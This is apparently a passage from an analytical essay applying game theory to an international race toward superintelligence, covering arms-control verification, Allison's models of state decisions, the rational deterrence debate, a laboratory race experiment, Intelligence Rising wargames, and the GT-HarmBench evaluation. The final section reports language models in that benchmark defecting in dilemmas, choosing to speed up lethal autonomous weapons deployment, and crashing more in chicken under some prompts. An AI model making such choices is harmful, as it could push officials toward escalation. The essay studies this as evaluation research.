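Arms control agreements are rare even though arms races are expensive. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this to a tradeoff between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may also show its rival how to attack it. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the tradeoff is worst for technologies that have similar-looking military and civilian uses and that are present throughout a country's economy and armed forces.

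General-purpose AI fits that description, so Katzke and Futerman do not expect arms control to work for AI as a whole. They are more hopeful about ASI. Building it would require the very largest data centres, which rivals can observe from outside, and because ASI does not exist yet, it is not part of any country's economy. States could limit what inspectors learn about their military AI by running it on separate computers from those used to train ASI. Martin and Kelly (2026) similarly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

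Katzke and Futerman concede that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites, if they needed much less computing power, or if ASI emerged gradually from the models that companies already sell. In the last case, inspectors would have to examine commercial systems that businesses and armed forces were using every day, where the tradeoff between transparency and security is worst.

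## Whether states behave like players in a game

Presidents sign arms control agreements, but agencies, legislatures, companies and later presidents have to keep them. The race models leave these actors out by treating each state as a single player whose payoffs stay the same throughout the game and determine what it does.

### The state as one player

Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, observed that most people explain foreign policy as if each nation were a single rational person. In this view, which Allison called Model I, a nation has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of where each option leads. This is very close to a player in game theory. To explain an action, an analyst looks for a goal that would have made it reasonable. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush of RAND used this method to explain why the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba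 in 1962. They rejected the idea that the Soviet Union was testing American intentions, because it was also installing a second type of missile that was more expensive and easier to see.

Allison offered two alternatives. In Model II, an apparent national choice is the output of large organisations following their usual routines. In Model III, it is the result of bargaining among officials who want different things. Allison compared the three models to a chess game in which an observer sees only the moves. The observer would assume that one person was playing to win, but separate organisations might each be moving their own pieces by routine, or several people might be bargaining over every move. For example, a rook move that loses Black a knight looks like a blunder, but it makes sense if someone on Black's side mainly wanted the rook to become more important.

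Allison accepted that Model I is a useful shorthand for many purposes. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of Model I and its two alternatives and concluded that all three "require substantial reformulation".

Equilibrium reasoning requires each state to have payoffs, but a divided government may not have any. Suppose three officials decide a state's AI policy by majority vote. The options are to race, to sign a treaty with foreign inspections, or to pause alone. The security adviser dislikes racing but dislikes foreign inspectors even more.

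| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defence minister** | Race | Treaty | Pause alone |
| **Foreign minister** | Treaty | Pause alone | Race |
| **Security adviser** | Pause alone | Race | Treaty |

Two of the three officials prefer racing to a treaty, two prefer a treaty to pausing alone, and two prefer pausing alone to racing. Each official has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no assignment of utilities to the three options can represent them. The order of the votes therefore decides the policy. If the officials first choose between racing and a treaty, racing wins and then loses to pausing alone. If they first choose between a treaty and pausing alone, the treaty wins and then loses to racing.

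An analyst can repair the model by making the officials the players. Nash's theorem applies to a game between six officials just as it does to one between two states. But the analyst then needs to know every official's payoffs, the voting rules and who controls the agenda. Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions for equilibrium are also harder to meet with more than two players.

The simpler model is adequate if everyone with a say agrees on the comparisons that matter. For example, racing is dominant if the officials all agree that racing alone is better than a mutual pause and that mutual racing is better than pausing alone, even if they disagree about everything else.

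### The American position in autumn 2026

A government's payoffs may not be fixed even when one person makes the decisions. On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

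In the LessWrong model described earlier, someone who thinks the danger is a hoax sets the chance of doom at zero. Racing is then the dominant strategy, and two states get the same payoff whether both race or both pause, so a treaty would gain them nothing. The early November remark suggests that the speaker puts the chance above zero and that the United States would rather race than fall behind a racing China. But it doesn't show whether the United States would still race if China held back, as it would in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt.

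A model that assigns catastrophe a fixed harm and a fixed probability cannot represent both the September and the November remarks if Trump meant both. Trump may have come to think the danger more likely, in which case an analyst should change the probability. He may instead have been responding to voters, since midterm elections fell in early November, and he may change course again when voters do. Or he may have been speaking to different audiences, in which case neither remark is good evidence of what the United States would do.

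A model can allow for such changes by giving American policy a chance of reversing each year. In the RAND stag hunt with a shared cost of 3, China should pause only if it is more than 53 per cent sure that the United States will pause too. If the United States starts by pausing but has a 20 per cent chance each year of switching to racing, the chance that it is still pausing is 64 per cent after two years and 51 per cent after three. If China had to commit in advance, and AGI would arrive at the end of the period, China could accept a two-year pause but not a three-year one. This would be true even if every American president who signed the agreement were sincere.

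Companies complicate the analysis further because their payoffs differ from their government's. In the same stag hunt, racing against a pausing rival brings a competitive gain of 1.6 and a cost of 3, so each government would rather pause if the other does. Suppose a company gets the whole gain but counts only half of the cost, because it ignores harm to others. Racing is then worth 0.1 more to the company than pausing if the rival pauses, and 1.6 more if the rival races. The two governments would be in a stag hunt while their leading companies were in a prisoner's dilemma. An analyst would need to know whether governments or companies control the pace of development before saying which game the countries are playing.

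### Do leaders calculate?

Political scientists had a similar argument about deterrence in the journal *World Politics* in January 1989. They disagreed in particular about whether leaders weigh costs, benefits and probabilities as deterrence theory requires.

Lebow and Stein (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory*, wrote that deterrence theories generally make four assumptions about a leader who might start a conflict:

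- The leader chooses suitable means to reach a goal.
- The leader will take risks in order to gain something.
- Domestic politics does not limit the leader's choices.
- The leader knows whether their own side is the challenger or the defender.

According to Lebow and Stein, case studies contradict these assumptions. Leaders who gamble for gain are fairly uncommon, and some leaders calculate as the theory expects but then act against its predictions. They cite several studies that attribute Nikita Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba to his wish to avoid a loss. They also mention the Egyptian war minister who believed in May 1967 that Egypt's forces could cope if the US Sixth Fleet intervened on Israel's side. They conclude that the theories describe "nonexistent decision makers operating in nonexistent environments".

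Fear of loss can change what a state does even if it doesn't change how the state ranks the outcomes. In the RAND stag hunt, a state gets 6 if both pause, 4.6 if it races alone, 3 if both race and 1.4 if it pauses alone. Suppose these numbers measure material results, and a government feels a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain. If it sees mutual racing as normal, only pausing alone feels like a loss, and the government has to be about 70 per cent sure that its rival will pause before it does so itself. If it sees a mutual pause as normal, every other outcome feels like a loss, and it has to be only 53 per cent sure, the same as if it felt losses and gains equally. Two governments with the same interests could therefore act differently because one is already used to a race.

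Jervis, in *Rational Deterrence*, took a middle position. Many of the case studies contradict one older version of deterrence theory but are compatible with other versions that also assume rational leaders. Other cases show leaders behaving inconsistently, which no version that assumes rational leaders can explain. Jervis's most important point for AI races is that a theory of rational choice does not supply a leader's values and beliefs, so researchers have to learn them by studying the leader. Mueller's warning about preventive attacks, for example, depends on what leaders believe AGI could do.

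Achen and Snidal defended the theory in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (1989). They argued that case studies are good for suggesting ideas but bad for testing them, partly because of how researchers choose the cases. When deterrence works well, no crisis occurs, so there is nothing to study. The crises that do occur are hard to classify. One study counted the 1958 confrontation over Quemoy, an island China was shelling, as a success for deterrence, another counted it as a failure, and a third left it out because it was not acute enough.

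Statistical studies can also understate how well deterrence works. Achen and Snidal imagine a study in which sharing a superpower ally appears to lower the chance of war between two countries by 10 per cent. If half of the pairs in the sample were never hostile, the reduction among the hostile pairs is 20 per cent.

Achen and Snidal disagreed with each other about whether leaders consciously calculate expected payoffs, but both thought it did not matter as long as leaders behave as if they did, just as an athlete can play well without solving equations. Jervis replied that leaders face far more complicated problems than athletes do, face them less often, and seldom get clear feedback. His reply is especially strong for a race to superintelligence, because no leader has had a chance to practise one.

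Achen and Snidal also conceded that nobody had yet produced a fully satisfactory version of deterrence as a game of incomplete information, and they quoted Harrison Wagner's remark that "the rational theory of deterrence" does not exist. This did not trouble them, because people could believe Newton's laws before physicists fully understood gravity. But astronomers could check Newton's laws against the movements of the planets. Without a record of AI races to check against, a prediction about one depends much more on the game used to make it. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* shows how serious a problem with the game can be. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium in chicken, so theorists who use that game to model the superpowers have to assume that states are rational when others deter them and irrational when they make threats themselves.

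The two camps agreed more than their language suggests. George and Smoke (1989), in *Deterrence and Foreign Policy*, noted that Achen and Snidal did not consider deductive theory sufficient by itself and agreed that case studies could help develop it. Neither camp claimed that an analyst could predict a government's choice from a payoff table without evidence about that government.

### What people do in laboratory races

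Experiments avoid part of this difficulty because the researcher sets the payoffs. In Flood and Dresher's 1950 prisoner's dilemma, both players knew there would be 100 rounds, so in equilibrium they would have defected in every one. Instead, they both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in only 14.

A much larger experiment from 2026 used a game that resembles an AI race. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. They played in pairs, with each player representing a company. In every round, a player could develop its technology safely and advance one step, or develop it unsafely, advance one and a half steps and receive a higher immediate payment. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 per cent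 chance of being the last.

The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a winner who had always been unsafe, and half that for a winner who had been unsafe half of the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han first calculated the equilibria for players who must always be safe or always unsafe. Here p is the maximum risk, and the payoffs are in the experiment's currency.

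| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

If p is below about 51.5 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, there are two equilibria, one where both are safe and one where both are unsafe, as in a stag hunt. Above 92.1 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe.

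These thresholds change if players can also copy their rival's last move. A player who is unsafe in the first round and safe afterwards will finish half a step ahead of one who is always safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. Always being safe is therefore not an equilibrium strategy in the larger game at any of the three levels of risk. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safely and then copy each other, which leads to safe choices throughout.

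The next table compares the share of unsafe choices in these equilibria with the share in people's choices from the second round on. It leaves out equilibria in which players randomise.

| Maximum risk | Always safe or always unsafe | Copying also allowed | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| **60%** | 0% or 100% | 100% | 56% |
| **90%** | 0% or 100% | 0% | 56% |

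The equilibrium of the larger game switches from entirely unsafe to entirely safe as the risk rises from 60 to 90 per cent, but people's behaviour did not change. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that the higher risk would make people more careful and that their general taste for risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later.

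People did respond to their rivals, and the odds that a player would be unsafe more than doubled if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. This looks like tit for tat, a strategy people often use in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The evidence for the finding that gives the paper its title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to be unsafe if both players had been safe in the previous round, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han describe all these findings about rivals and race position as exploratory.

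They also built a model in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. The model reproduced the small difference between the groups, but it fitted best when earnings had very little influence on which strategies spread.

People who had passed a test on the rules did not play the equilibrium of a simple game with known payoffs. Anyone who predicts that governments will play the equilibrium of a much less clear game therefore needs some evidence that governments are better at this. They may be, since they have expert staff and far more at stake than the £2 in the experiment. The experiment also differs from most AI race models because its setbacks hurt only the winner. A frightened player could stay safe by losing, but a state cannot escape a shared catastrophe by losing the race.

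### Playing governments

Researchers who use role-playing games give up control over payoffs to study a richer situation. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about the future of AI, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, who formed four teams representing two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams chose their actions without seeing what the others were doing. A facilitator then decided what happened, often by rolling dice.

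When research was public, the companies almost always began to race. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few sessions, and they often broke those agreements. In quite a few sessions, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, even though the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every session and many of the players knew a good deal about AI safety.

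The sessions also bear on Allison's objection, because treating a state as one player described China better than the United States. Players representing the Chinese government and a Chinese company usually behaved as one team, and often sat together without being told to. American companies more often acted behind their government's back. The United States also held an election every two turns, which represented four years, and the government team sometimes used its actions to try to win. When power passed from a Democrat to a Republican, earlier agreements usually suffered.

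That difference may be due more to the players than to the two countries. Most sessions took place in the United States, Britain or elsewhere in Europe, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players were less comfortable portraying Chinese leaders. Even Americans had trouble switching from portraying a president of one party to portraying one of the other.

The other findings have a similar weakness. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and are among the paper's authors. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and the paper mostly calls things "common" without saying how often they happened. Some results were partly built into the rules. The designers made companies race ahead of governments unless governments acted early, and after a treaty the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it wanted to comply or defect. Gruetzemacher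 and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

The sessions are therefore poor evidence of how often governments would break a treaty or attack a rival. They are better evidence of the actions that a payoff table with only "race" and "pause" omits. Players stole research, bribed foreign employees, nationalised companies and blockaded ports. In about a third of the most recent sessions, China moved against Taiwan mainly because of its chip factories. An analyst could use the sessions to list the actions and players for a formal model, and use other sources to estimate the payoffs.

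### Asking a language model

Governments may also take advice from AI models, whose choices are much easier to test. *GT-HarmBench* presented 15 language models with 1,535 scenarios, each a game between two players told as a story. Each model played both sides. The two choices together produced the highest total payoff in 61 per cent of cases overall, but the results varied with the game:

| Game | Highest total payoff |
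|---|---|
| **Chicken** | 77% |
| **Stag hunt** | 57% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 47% |

The models differed from one another even more. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. In the scenario about lethal autonomous weapons, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment. The advice a defence minister gets could therefore depend on which company supplied the software. More capable models did not consistently do better.

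The models' choices also depended on the wording. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, equilibrium choices in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken rose by 7.7 percentage points on average, and choices that produced the highest total payoff fell by 10.6. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium action in 91 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas. An official who describes a dispute with a rival as a payoff table may therefore get more aggressive advice than one who describes it in words.

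This does not show that the models were irrational when they cooperated. The numbers in a scenario are the payoffs assigned to the two players, and a model may have been trained to give weight to other people's welfare as well. But a government that cares only about its own payoff would do better to ignore advice to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. If two rival governments consulted the same cooperative model, both would be better off if they both followed its advice than if neither did, but each would still have a reason to disregard it.

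Changes to the prompts for six of the models, meant to improve the results, had mixed effects. Adding a trusted mediator, who gives each side a private recommendation, raised the share of cases with the highest total payoff from 62 to 93 per cent. Other changes made crashes more common in chicken, the game closest to a military crisis. Both sides went straight ahead in 6 per cent of the original cases, 26 per cent when the players could exchange messages first, and 38 per cent when they could sign contracts. A model that predicted the other side would swerve often drove on, which is the best response to a swerve but leads to a crash when both sides reason that way. Two governments that each receive a reassuring message in a crisis could make the same mistake.

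GPT-5.1 wrote and screened the scenarios and was also one of the models tested, and human reviewers checked only 30 of them. Each scenario involved a single choice, whereas a real crisis gives both sides time to react. The models tested are also older than the leading models of late 2026, which may choose differently. A government can fix this last problem for its own advice by running the same scenarios on the model it actually uses, but it can't run them on its rival's cabinet.
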